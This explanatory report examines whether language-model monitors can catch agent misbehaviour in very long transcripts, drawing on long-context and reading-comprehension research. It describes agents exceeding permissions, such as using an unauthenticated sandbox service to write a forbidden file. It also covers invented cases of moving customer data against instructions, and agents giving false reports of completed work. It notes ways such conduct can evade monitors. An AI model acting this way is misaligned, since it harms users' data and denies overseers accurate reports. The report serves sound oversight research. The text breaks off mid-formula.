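# Can language models reliably oversee very long agent transcripts and codebases?

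## What a monitor reads and why length matters

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Coding agents like Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot read files, change them, run tests and try again when the tests fail, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. An agent can also do things its user never wanted. It may delete data, weaken a security setting, or cheat on a test and report success. The organisations that run agents therefore want a check on what happened, and increasingly they give that job to a second language model. AI companies, outside testers and governments already use models in this way during training, evaluation and deployment, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

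### The agent transcript

The monitor, a second model, reads the agent transcript, which is the full record of one run. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) collected about 4,300 sessions of day-to-day work with Claude Code and Codex. Both products log the same kinds of entry: the user's messages, the agent model's reasoning, the text it shows the user, each tool call with its arguments, and each tool result. The transcript grows in a loop. The agent's model reads everything so far and calls a tool, the software appends the result, and the model reads the longer transcript again, until it has an answer for the user.

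In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to speed up a company's nightly data export. A few entries near the start of the log might look like this:

| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | instruction | Make the nightly export faster. Customer records must stay on our own servers. |
| 13 | reasoning | The export may be writing uncompressed files. Check the settings first. |
| 14 | tool call | open export/settings.yaml |
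| 15 | tool result | destination: store-2, compress: off |
| 16 | tool call | in export/settings.yaml, set compress: on |
| 17 | tool result | file saved, 1 line changed |

The tool results here are shorter than realistic ones. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the record typically grew by more than 1,700 tokens (units of text, each a little under a word) at every step, while the model's output averaged 690 tokens a step in Claude Code and 415 in Codex. Most of a transcript is therefore text that the agent did not write, such as file contents, test output and search listings. An outside reader may also be unable to read the agent's reasoning, because both products encrypt it in the logs they leave on a user's machine.

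### The monitor and its errors

A monitor is a language model that reads a transcript or code and judges whether the agent misbehaved. Its prompt usually describes the kinds of behaviour to look for, includes the transcript or code, and asks for a verdict. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the usual arrangement inside the large AI companies. The monitor reviews transcripts after the agent has acted and flags suspicious ones, and human reviewers then examine the flagged activity and decide how to respond.

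*How does information access affect LLM monitors* compares, among other arrangements, monitors that see only the agent's actions, only its reasoning, or both. The choice matters because, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out, success depends on the agent as well as the monitor, and some agents leave more revealing traces than others. The monitor gives either a yes or no or a suspicion score, for instance from 0 to 100, and cases that score above a set threshold go to a person.

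Two numbers describe how good the verdicts are. Recall is the share of truly bad transcripts that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Suppose a company runs a monitor over 20 bad transcripts and 2,000 harmless ones. If the monitor flags 15 of the bad ones and 40 of the harmless ones, its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 40/2,000, or 2%. Neither figure means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Even with a false positive rate of only 2%, 40 of the 55 cases that reviewers receive are false alarms, because harmless transcripts are so much more common.

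Nobody knows how many bad transcripts real traffic contains, so a monitor's recall is hard to measure directly. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks instead. Their staff construct transcripts containing the sort of harmful action a misaligned model might take, then count how many the monitor flags. The less these attacks resemble real ones, the less useful the count is as an estimate of recall, and length is one way they can differ.

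### Tokens, context windows and attention

Language models process text as tokens, which may be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in a request to a Claude model counts towards this limit, including tool results and the model's answer. Many current Claude models have a window of one million tokens.

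The amount of text that fits in a million tokens depends on the model. Morph's *Claude Context Window Size (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's guide that draws on Anthropic's documentation, puts it at about 750,000 words for older Claude models and about 555,000 for newer ones, which split the same text into about 30% more tokens. A transcript that measured 800,000 tokens for an older model can therefore take about 1,040,000 for a newer one, too many for a million-token window.

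Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation is attention. The model represents every token as a list of numbers. As it processes a token, it scores each earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. It repeats this in each layer. The model can therefore draw on any earlier passage, but every additional token takes a share of the same total weight. The weights rise exponentially with the scores, so in a simplified calculation, a token that scores 10 points above all the others counts for as much as about 22,000 of them. Among 10,000 tokens it would receive 69% of the weight. Among a million it would receive about 2%, and the rest would go to irrelevant text. Real models run many such operations in parallel, and training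 can widen the gaps between scores, so the calculation illustrates a difficulty with long inputs but doesn't set a fixed limit.

The effect appeared as soon as models had long context windows. According to Understanding AI, in November 2023 Greg Kamradt put a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a long document and asked two new models about it. GPT-4 Turbo, which could accept 128,000 tokens, and Claude 2.1, which could accept 200,000, both answered worse as the document grew. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) kept their tasks deliberately simple and varied only the input length. Performance across 18 models still fell as inputs grew, often unevenly.

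Newer models do better. In March 2026, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reported that both models keep their recall accuracy across the full million tokens. (Recall here means retrieving a detail from the text, not a monitor's recall.) Yet Anthropic's developer guide still warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. Both statements can be true, probably because the best models now do plain look-ups reliably but still do worse on more demanding uses of long text. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), which tested four leading open models on long search tasks, describes models that settle too early on an uncertain answer.

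The average hides large differences between monitors. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with a key detail at the midpoint. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop. Sixty-four turns is not very long for a coding agent.

Such a failure also produces no error message. Anthropic's interface returns one when an input exceeds the window, but when the input fits and the model uses it poorly, the answer comes back as usual. *Why long context fails*, a lesson from the online school DeepLearning.AI, calls the point where performance begins to slip the effective context length, and puts it at only 20% of the window in some cases. A monitor past that point can still return "no misbehaviour found", and whoever receives that verdict cannot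 tell it from a reliable one.

### How long the records are

Most agent sessions are short. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. The median session involved 15 calls to the model and lasted about four minutes. But a tenth of sessions involved more than 100 calls, and a tenth lasted about three hours or more.

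The average Copilot session sent well over a million tokens to the model, but this total counts the same text many times because the agent resends its accumulated record at each call. The length of that record at a single step is a better guide. For Claude Code, Zhu and colleagues found a median length of about 126,000 tokens. The record exceeded 467,000 tokens at one step in ten and 918,000 at one in a hundred. These figures come from 37 Claude Code users, most of them presumably close to the research group, and long sessions weigh heavily in them because they contain more steps.

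A transcript can also outgrow the context window of the agent that produced it. When a session nears the limit, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary so the agent can continue, which is called compaction. Liu and colleagues saw it in only 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44% of all tokens. In Codex, where the context at each step levelled off at around 231,000 tokens, sessions with any compaction had about four on average. If the log keeps everything, the full record is roughly a million tokens long, so a monitor judging the whole run has to process more text than the agent ever had in view at once.

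Transcripts of long coding sessions often exceed 500,000 tokens. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerned an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, drew on roughly 1,300 transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long. Many commercial products have codebases of more than a million tokens, which is about 70,000 lines of code, assuming 35 characters per line and the ratio Morph gives for newer Claude models of about 2.5 characters per token.

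People cannot read this much. At 250 words a minute, a million tokens of ordinary prose, as tokenized by a newer Claude model, would take 37 hours to read. That is about a full working week for one transcript, and logs are slower to read than prose. At one million tokens each, the Hugging Face transcripts would have taken one person about 24 years to read. The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents.

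There are too many transcripts for people to read, even when each one is short. Seven members of METR's technical staff generated 5,305 Claude Code transcripts in January 2026, or about 24 per person per day. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Reading each of the Copilot sessions from that one week in June for just one minute would take more than 5,600 people working full time for a week.

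### Finding lines and putting them together

Misbehaviour is concentrated if a reader can recognise it from one short stretch of the record, such as a command that uploads the customer database to an unknown web address. To recognise distributed misbehaviour, a reader has to combine passages that are far apart and that each look ordinary alone.

In the export job from the invented log, for example, the agent opens a list of the company's storage machines at entry 380, and a note in the list marks store-7 as rented from an outside firm. At entry 1,322 the agent changes the export's destination from store-2 to store-7, which has faster disks. At entry 1,960 it tells the user that the export now takes four minutes and that it has followed all instructions. Looking up a machine and moving a job to a faster disk are both normal, but this move broke the instruction at entry 12 to keep customer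 records on the company's own servers. The agent made the move after opening a file that showed who owned the machine, and then gave the user a false report.

A good long-context model could easily answer if someone asked it which machines the company rents, or what the user had said about customer records. This is retrieval, which means finding a passage that is present in the input, and the look-up tests described above measure little else. Nobody asks a monitor such questions, because anyone who could would already suspect the answer. The monitor's task requires integration, which here means noticing, unprompted, that four entries scattered among nearly two thousand belong together, and drawing a conclusion that none of them states. Psychologists who study reading make a related distinction between remembering the wording of a text and building a situation model, a mental representation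 of the events it describes.

A monitor may therefore be able to retrieve any line it is asked for and still miss what several lines mean together. Whether language models can be trusted to oversee long-running agents depends largely on how often this happens in million-token records, and on how much it can be reduced by better testing and ways of reading.

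## How human readers connect statements that are far apart

Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how people combine statements from different parts of a text, and they have a fairly detailed theory of how this works. They have also found that people often fail to do it, even when the text is only a few paragraphs long and they remember both statements. A monitor could have the same weakness.

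### Wording, propositions and situation

In 1983 Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch proposed that readers represent a text at three levels. The surface level holds the wording. The text base holds the propositions, the individual claims the text makes regardless of wording. The situation model holds the events and circumstances the text describes, including much that the reader infers or already knew. Zwaan and Radvansky write in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (1998) that until the early 1980s many cognitive psychologists, perhaps most, took comprehension to mean representing the text and not the situation.

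A 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks shows why the third level is necessary. Some people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Later they often believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", the log. People who heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made this mistake. In both cases, the mistake changes one pronoun and makes an equally small change to the propositions. But the original and misremembered sentences describe the same scene only if the turtles are on the log, because a fish beneath them is then also beneath the log. People had remembered the scene, so they often confused the sentences when both described it.

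Zwaan and other researchers distinguish five dimensions of a situation model: time, space, cause, goal and protagonist. The last covers the people involved and, in many accounts, the important objects. The following applies these dimensions to the export job described earlier, in which a coding agent moved customer records to a rented machine.

| Dimension | What a reader of the log has to work out |
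|---|---|
| Time | The agent opened the list showing who owns store-7 before it moved the export there. |
| Space | The records left the company's own machines. |
| Cause | The export became faster because store-7 has faster disks. |
| Goal | The user wanted a faster export and also wanted the records kept in-house. |
| Protagonist and objects | The store-7 in the settings file is the store-7 in the list of machines. |

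None of the rows on time, space, goal or objects is difficult alone, but a reader who gets any one of them wrong may judge the log harmless.

A reader can link each sentence to the one before it without forming a situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky borrow an example from Samet and Schank that begins with a fight between two Danish fishmongers. The passage moves to one man's cousin in prison, then to the cousin's age, a conviction and time spent in Italy, and ends with a wife's lost bathing cap and double-parked car. Every sentence is explicitly linked to the previous one, but together they don't describe a single situation. An agent transcript is easy to read in this way, one link at a time, because each tool result is obviously connected to the call above it.

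Knowledge of the subject helps readers a great deal. Zwaan and Radvansky also describe a study in which schoolchildren read about a football match. Children of about nine who knew the game well recalled 54% of the text's ideas, while children four school years older who knew little about football recalled 42%. The younger children could fit what they read into what they already knew, instead of building the situation almost from nothing as the older ones had to.

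### How an interpretation settles

Kintsch's (1988) construction-integration model explains how a reader could reach a sensible interpretation without knowing in advance which inferences will matter. In the construction phase, the reader turns a sentence into propositions and adds whatever its words call up from memory, relevant or not. These items form a network, with positive links between items that support each other or mention the same thing and negative links between items that cannot both be true. In the integration phase, activation flows along the links until it stops changing. (Integration here means only this settling, which is narrower than combining distant passages.) The reader makes many inferences in parallel, as Kintsch (2005) puts it, and the settling quickly deactivates the irrelevant ones.

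Take the sentence "The server dropped the tray." The word "server" can call up a waiter or a computer. A much simplified network needs four items:

- the statement that a server dropped a tray
- the idea that the server is a waiter
- the idea that the server is a computer
- the background knowledge that restaurants use trays

Suppose the statement has a link of 0.5 to each of the other items. The waiter and the restaurant have a supporting link of 0.5, the waiter and the computer have an inhibiting link of −0.5, and every item has a link of 1 to itself. The statement starts with an activation of 1 and the rest start at 0. At each step, an item's new activation is the sum of all the current activations, each multiplied by its link to that item. Any negative result becomes 0, and every result is then divided by the largest to keep activations between 0 and 1.

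| Step | Statement | Waiter | Computer | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| Settled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At step 2, for instance, the waiter meaning receives 0.5 from the statement, 0.5 from itself and 0.25 from the restaurant, and loses 0.25 to the computer meaning, for a total of 1.0. The computer meaning receives nothing from the restaurant and reaches 0.75. The statement reaches 1.75, and dividing by that gives 0.57 for the waiter and 0.43 for the computer. The two meanings start with equal values, but the computer's falls behind because nothing else in the network supports it.

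Human working memory is too small to hold a whole text in one such network. The model therefore processes the text in cycles of roughly a sentence, and only a few of the most active propositions carry over from one cycle to the next. Neighbouring statements are automatically in the network together, but distant ones are only if something brings the earlier statement back from long-term memory.

### Bridging inferences

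Readers sometimes have to go back to an earlier statement to understand a sentence. *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract* (Clark and Haviland, 1977) describes how they do this. The reader divides the sentence into given information, which is presented as already known, and new information. The reader then searches memory for something that matches the given information and attaches the new information to it. If nothing matches, the reader has to make a bridging inference, that is, infer the missing link between the new statement and an earlier one.

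In 1974, Haviland and Clark measured how much longer readers take to understand a sentence when they have to infer its connection to the previous one. Sixteen people read pairs of sentences and pressed a button once they felt they had understood the second. In one version, they read that Horace got some beer out of the car, and then that the beer was warm. In the other, he got out some picnic supplies, so readers had to infer that the supplies included beer. Readers took 835 milliseconds on average to understand the second sentence when the first had mentioned the beer, and 1,016 when it had not.

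Readers in the first experiment might have been faster simply because they saw the word "beer" twice. Haviland and Clark therefore ran it again with a first sentence saying that Horace was especially fond of beer, which repeats the word but doesn't introduce any actual beer. Readers still took longer over the second sentence, at 1,168 milliseconds against 1,031 when the first sentence had introduced some beer. A third experiment, with 27 people, used words such as "again" and "still". Readers took 1,323 milliseconds over a sentence saying that Larry got drunk again this Christmas if they had just read that he got drunk last Christmas, and 1,397 if they had read only that he went to a lot of parties.

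In all these cases, the second sentence is visibly incomplete on its own. "The beer" makes no sense until the reader works out which beer is meant. But the decisive step in the export log, the move to store-7 at entry 1,322, makes complete sense by itself, and nothing in it prompts the reader to look back at the ownership note at entry 380 or the instruction at entry 12.

### Whether readers connect distant passages unprompted

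Psychologists disagreed in the early 1990s about how readers connect statements that are far apart. Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff set out the minimalist position in 1992, which holds that a reader with no special goal automatically makes only those inferences that hold neighbouring sentences together or that rest on information the reader can recall quickly and easily. They argued that other inferences require a deliberate strategy. Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso replied in 1994 with the constructionist position, which holds that readers routinely ask why things happen and why the text mentions them. On this view, readers answer these questions by trying to make the whole text coherent, and will connect an action with a goal stated much earlier. The constructionists allowed exceptions, such as when someone is only proofreading for spelling.

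A minimalist reader of the export log would pass over entry 1,322, while a constructionist reader would ask why the agent chose store-7. But the constructionist reader might find the answer "because it has faster disks" and stop there. Searching for explanations helps catch distributed misbehaviour only if the reader keeps looking after finding an innocent explanation.

Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien published the best-known test of the two positions in 1993. Their readers met a character called Mary, whose description either agreed or conflicted with something she did later. In the conflicting version, she was a strict vegetarian. A few sentences later, as *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* recounts, she ordered a cheeseburger and fries. The sentences in between continued the story without returning to the description. The order made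 sense given the sentences around it, so readers who checked only for local sense should have read it at normal speed. But readers slowed down when the order conflicted with the earlier description.

That result counts against strict minimalism, although a minimalist can reply that the description was still easy to recall. Much of the later work therefore concerns how the earlier passage comes back to mind. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) summarises an account in which this happens passively. The current sentence activates anything in memory that resembles it, the reader links the two, and a fast and fairly crude comparison checks whether they match. The comparison works on shared features and can miss a conflict in how those features relate.

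If that is right, the distance between two statements matters less than how closely they resemble each other. "Cheeseburger" is obviously related to "vegetarian". In the export log, entry 1,322 and the ownership note both contain the name store-7, so a reader who reaches the entry has a fair chance of remembering the note. The entry shares almost no wording with the instruction that customer records must stay on the company's own servers, so the reader is less likely to remember that instruction. An agent trying to hide its conduct could weaken the resemblance further, for example by copying the data to a file with an unrelated name.

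### Registering a conflict without noticing it

Readers who slow down at an inconsistent sentence may still not notice the inconsistency. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, first confirmed that readers slowed down at inconsistent sentences and at the sentences just after them. In the next experiment, they asked people to judge whether such sentences were consistent with the story, and people missed almost half of the inconsistencies. When they turned the same sentences into direct questions, accuracy no longer differed measurably between the consistent and inconsistent versions, so the readers evidently had the facts available but had failed to use them.

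Frick and Schüler repeated the judgement task with 180 people and 20 stories of under 200 words each. In one story, two men in a park see others playing cards. After some unrelated sentences, one of the men wants to go back to the chess game. After seeing a worked example of an inconsistency, participants judged whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. They caught 57% of the inconsistent sentences (a monitor's recall) and wrongly objected to about 4% of the consistent ones (its false positive rate).

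Most participants remembered the card game from the earlier passage. In a memory test at the end, between 66% and 74% chose it when asked what the men had been playing, and about another 10% said that the story mentioned both games. Pictures of the earlier scene did not change how many conflicts participants caught. In two further experiments, people missed even more conflicts when the conflicting detail appeared only in a picture.

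Children can also know two facts without connecting them. Markman's *Realizing That You Don't Understand* (1979) reports that even 12-year-olds accepted a sizable share of essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies, although they could recall the relevant information when questioned and could do the necessary reasoning. They noticed contradictions more often when the essay stated them explicitly than when they had to infer them.

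The adults in these experiments read very short texts with exactly the right goal and still missed around two conflicts in five. This weakens the idea that a suitable reading goal is enough. Goals have an important role in both the minimalist and the constructionist positions, and a monitor's prompt is in effect a reading goal.

### The illusion of knowing

People who miss a contradiction usually don't feel they have missed anything. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students short expository texts on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. The students knew some texts contained contradictions and were asked to find them. The contradiction was always between the last two sentences, and students could reread as much as they liked. Half the students read a single paragraph, and the other half read the same paragraph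 after two introductory ones.

The experiment also varied whether the contradictory information was presented as already known or as new. One text said that public opinion was changing erratically. Its last sentence either referred to "this stability", as though the reader already knew of it, or concluded that opinions were stabilising, as though this were news. Students then rated how well they had understood the text from 1 to 4. Those who missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4 were counted as having an illusion of knowing.

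| Text | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and felt they understood |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, contradiction worded as known | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph, contradiction worded as new | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs, contradiction worded as known | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, contradiction worded as new | 62% | 51% |

The two extra paragraphs came before the contradictory sentences, which were unchanged and no further apart, but misses roughly doubled or tripled. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers can connect the last sentence to more parts of a longer text, and that connecting it to another part hides the conflict. They also tested whether students with longer texts were more reluctant to report a contradiction, and found no sign that they were. False alarms on texts without a contradiction were more common with three paragraphs (30%) than with one (17%), though longer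 texts also contain more sentences to object to.

The students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the contradiction. Across the four conditions, they gave high confidence ratings in 80% of the cases where they had found it and in 68% of those where they had missed it. Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand a text until some part of the process fails noticeably, as when they meet an unknown technical term. Readers who never compare the two contradictory statements don't experience such a failure.

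They explain the effect of grammar by proposing that readers match known information against memory and add new information to it. An experiment by Hornby, which Clark and Haviland describe, suggests the opposite. People heard a sentence and then saw a picture for a twentieth of a second. When the picture showed a girl petting a cat, they missed the error 39% of the time if the sentence named the wrong person as the one petting the cat, and 72% of the time if it presented it as known that someone was petting a dog. With so little time, they apparently checked what was presented as new and trusted what was presented as known. Wording affects which falsehoods people catch, but the effect depends on the task, so these studies are a poor basis for predicting which phrasing in an agent's report would mislead a monitor.

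Glenberg and colleagues had earlier run two pilot studies that more closely resemble distributed misbehaviour. They used a 1,600-word text in which a late sentence contradicted something that earlier passages implied but did not state. In the first study, 92% of the 24 readers said they were fairly or very certain that they understood the contradictory passage. In the second, 95% were confident, and interviews found nobody who had noticed the contradiction without mentioning it. But these readers were not looking for contradictions, and many had not felt sure of the earlier material. The pilots are therefore better evidence of misplaced confidence than of how well readers detect contradictions when they search for them.

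In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) found that many readers failed to notice contradictions in short paragraphs. When those readers later recalled the text, they frequently left out one or both of the conflicting statements, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch accounted for these failures with simulations based on the construction-integration model, in which comprehension works normally except that important statements receive too much weight.

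The effect appears in a small network of the kind used above, where a topic and two contradictory statements each have a link of 1 to themselves. Each statement is linked to the topic at 0.5, and the two statements are linked to each other at −0.2. Both statements settle at 0.61 of the topic's activation, so a reader would have both in mind and could compare them. If the earlier statement's link to itself rises from 1 to 2, as if the reader believed it too firmly, the later statement settles at less than 0.01 of the earlier one's activation, and the reader would in effect no longer have it in mind. A reader convinced from the first thousand entries that an agent is diligently speeding up an export could likewise lose track of the entry that doesn't fit. Richter and Singer (2017) also note that readers often fail to revise their understanding when they should.

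### What carries over to monitors

None of this shows that language models read as people do. People struggle to connect distant statements largely because working memory is small, so they have to retrieve earlier passages from long-term memory. A transformer can draw on its whole input at every step, so its trouble with long inputs has a different cause. The experiments also used texts ranging from a few sentences to 1,600 words, mostly with students or online volunteers. A million-token transcript is hundreds of times longer and mostly not prose. A model might fail in the same places as people for different reasons, or easily do what people find hard.

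Researchers have begun to test models directly on related abilities. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) described the contents of several boxes and then a series of changes, such as moving an object from one box to another, and tested whether models could work out what each box finally contained. This task is the simplest form of the protagonist-and-objects row in the table above. Of the models tested without special training, only the GPT-3.5 family, which had learned from large amounts of code, succeeded. Those models are now long out of date, and agents that work for hours on real software must track far more than a few boxes.

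Detecting plot holes is closer to what the human experiments tested. For *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), Kabir Ahuja, Melanie Sclar and Yulia Tsvetkov altered human-written stories so that events contradicted facts the story had established. The leading models of the time had trouble telling flawed stories from sound ones, even when allowed more reasoning, and did markedly worse on longer stories. Newer models are much stronger, so the size of that drop is weak evidence about monitors in use today. But the stories were far shorter than typical agent transcripts, and the models could see the whole text.

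The human research is most useful for designing tests. Singer and colleagues found out why their readers failed by having them judge whether the material was consistent and also asking direct questions about it. Researchers can test a monitor the same way, by having it judge whether the agent misbehaved in the export log and then, in a separate run, asking it who owns store-7 and where the user wanted the customer records kept. If it gets the questions wrong, it has a retrieval problem, and a shorter input or a better long-context model may help. If it answers both correctly but had judged the log harmless, it could find the facts but did not connect them, and getting better at looking up facts would not fix that.

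## Deciding what evidence the misbehaviour would leave

Asking a monitor who owns store-7 is a fair test only because the log contains the answer. Some misbehaviour leaves no evidence in the log, and some leaves evidence spread across several passages. It therefore makes sense to work out what evidence the misbehaviour of concern would leave, and where, before choosing a monitor or building a test for one.

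### Four places the evidence can lie

The examples in this table are invented.

| Where the evidence lies | Example | What the monitor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One telling line | The agent runs a command that switches off the company's backups. | Recognise the line |
| Two passages that conflict | The agent reports that all tests pass, but its last test run, 80,000 tokens earlier, ended in three failures. | Compare the passages |
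| A total or pattern over many steps | The agent may spend $500 on rented computers. It rents 60, at $9 each. | Keep count |
| Outside the record | A tool the agent calls sends a password file to a stranger and returns only "done". | Obtain another record |

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which one line reveals the misconduct. An agent had to save its answer in a folder that it had no permission to write to. It discovered that the service managing its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in, accepted requests without a password. It then had that service write the file with administrator rights. Anyone who knows what the service is can recognise the misconduct from the upload command. Such a line is harder to find in a longer transcript, but a reader who finds it can understand it just as easily.

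Conflicts are common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers sampled and checked 435 reports, and 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one conversation, the agent fixed a fault and reported that the fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or set of changes proposed for merging into the main code), but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. In another, the agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on showed an older version of the code. The fix and the health check were both real, so a reader has to compare times or version numbers to see the problem.

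Telling the monitor what kind of conflict to look for helps. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether a report contained any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. When they had it go through the report claim by claim, with checks based on known patterns of false reporting, it found 87.0%, and 91% of its accusations were correct, up from 79%. The same team designed the checks and labelled the claims, so part of the gain may come from the checks reflecting the team's own labelling standards.

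Misbehaviour that shows only in a total is harder to spot, because no single step need look wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and report on what they had covered. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a full review. No line of a transcript records that an agent skipped a file, so a monitor that reads for suspicious passages could go through every one of these transcripts and find none. Finding the gap requires comparing the files in the request with the files the agent opened. Smyth and colleagues had an ordinary program do this from the tool calls. They then gave a language model the result and the agent's report, without the transcript, and asked it only whether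 the report was honest about the gap.

Sometimes the record doesn't settle the matter. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. For 56 of them (14%), they still could not establish from the records what state the work had been in.

### A migration, worked through

Suppose a hotel company asks an agent to move its booking system to a new database. The transcript is 600,000 tokens long, and four passages in it matter.

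| Position in tokens | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9,000 | The user explains that contractors can read storage account 9026 and tells the agent to keep customer data out of it. |
| 312,000 | Before changing the format of a table called "guests", the agent saves a copy as batch-04. |
| 455,000 | The disk is nearly full, so the agent moves batch-01 to batch-09 to spare space in account 9026. |
| 598,000 | The agent reports that the migration is complete and that no customer data entered the contractors' account. |

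Saving a copy before a risky change is good practice, and clearing a full disk is routine. The report at the end is false, but nothing near it shows that. A monitor can catch the misconduct only by finding all four facts and making three links between them. Each link corresponds to part of a situation model, the reader's picture of what happened.

| Link | What the monitor has to establish | Part of the situation model |
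|---|---|---|
| Same data | batch-04 is a copy of "guests", and guests are customers. | Objects |
| Same account | The files went to the account that the user's rule was about. | Space |
| Rule still in force | Nobody had lifted the rule by the time the files moved. | Time and goal |

The account link is probably the easiest, because both passages contain the number 9026. The data link has no shared wording to help it.

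Whether the rule was still in force depends on everything between the two passages. If the user had written at token 200,000 that the contractors had left and lost their access, the move would have been harmless, and a monitor that extracted only the four passages in the table would have raised a false alarm. So although the conflict is between a few passages, the monitor must also check 446,000 tokens to confirm that the rule had not stopped applying.

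*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) names links like these. The software turns an agent's session into a graph that a human reviewer can explore, with six types of link between events, files and claims. In the migration, the user's rule "frames" the move to account 9026, the save at 312,000 "produces" batch-04, and the move "uses" it. None of the six types marks a contradiction, so a reviewer would have to notice that the claim about customer data has no "supports" link leading to it. A missing link is weak evidence, because a language model draws the links and may have overlooked one. LEDGER therefore keeps the recorded events, which a fixed program extracts, separate from the model's interpretation of them.

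### The chance of catching it

Suppose the monitor notices each of the four facts with probability 0.95, and that when it has noticed all four, it draws the right conclusion with probability 0.8. The chance of detection is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65

A monitor that finds any given fact 19 times out of 20 would therefore miss this misconduct about a third of the time. It would overlook a fact in 18.5% of all transcripts, and in another 16.3% it would find the facts but fail to connect them. Finding every fact would raise detection only to 0.80. If each of the three links had its own 0.8 chance of success, instead of 0.8 covering all three, detection would fall to 0.42.

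The multiplication assumes that noticing one fact makes the monitor neither more nor less likely to notice the others, which is probably not exactly true. A monitor that has read the user's rule attentively may then watch for account 9026, and one that reads a transcript carelessly may miss several facts at once. With four facts, this makes little difference. If no transcript contains more than one miss, the monitor overlooks something in 20% of transcripts and detection is 0.64. If the misses always occur together, it overlooks something in only 5% and detection is 0.76. With ten facts, the range widens to 0.40–0.76.

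The figure of 0.95 is a bigger worry. If it comes from direct questions, it measures only retrieval, and the monitor may notice facts less often unprompted. If it notices each fact with probability 0.80, the probability of detection drops to 0.33. The agent can also lower both probabilities, for example by giving a plausible reason for each step. Two readings would together catch 88% of such cases if their failures were independent, but a second reading adds nothing if the monitor fails on the same transcripts each time.

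The experiment on file reviews gives some idea of how real reviewers behave. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and recorded in advance every line a reader would need to identify each one, sometimes across several files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the necessary lines had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise, even though some of the agents missing lines had seen part of the evidence. As in the calculation, losing one necessary piece is nearly as bad as losing them all. The 83.2% covers both noticing the lines and linking them, because a line can enter a model's context without the model recognising its significance. It also averages over defects of very different difficulty, in collections small enough to fit in every model's context window.

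### When the transcript cannot settle the question

In a variant of the migration, the agent runs the company's clean-up script instead of moving the files itself. The script moves them to account 9026 and prints "done". It would also have printed "done" if it had deleted them, so the two transcripts could match word for word even though only one run exposed the customers' data. No figure for noticing or linking applies here, because the transcript doesn't show whether the files were moved or deleted.

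*The Oversight Gap* gives a proof of how much this limits a monitor. The measure it uses is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: bad transcripts that the monitor flags and harmless ones that it passes. In terms of recall and the false positive rate,

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × (recall − false positive rate)

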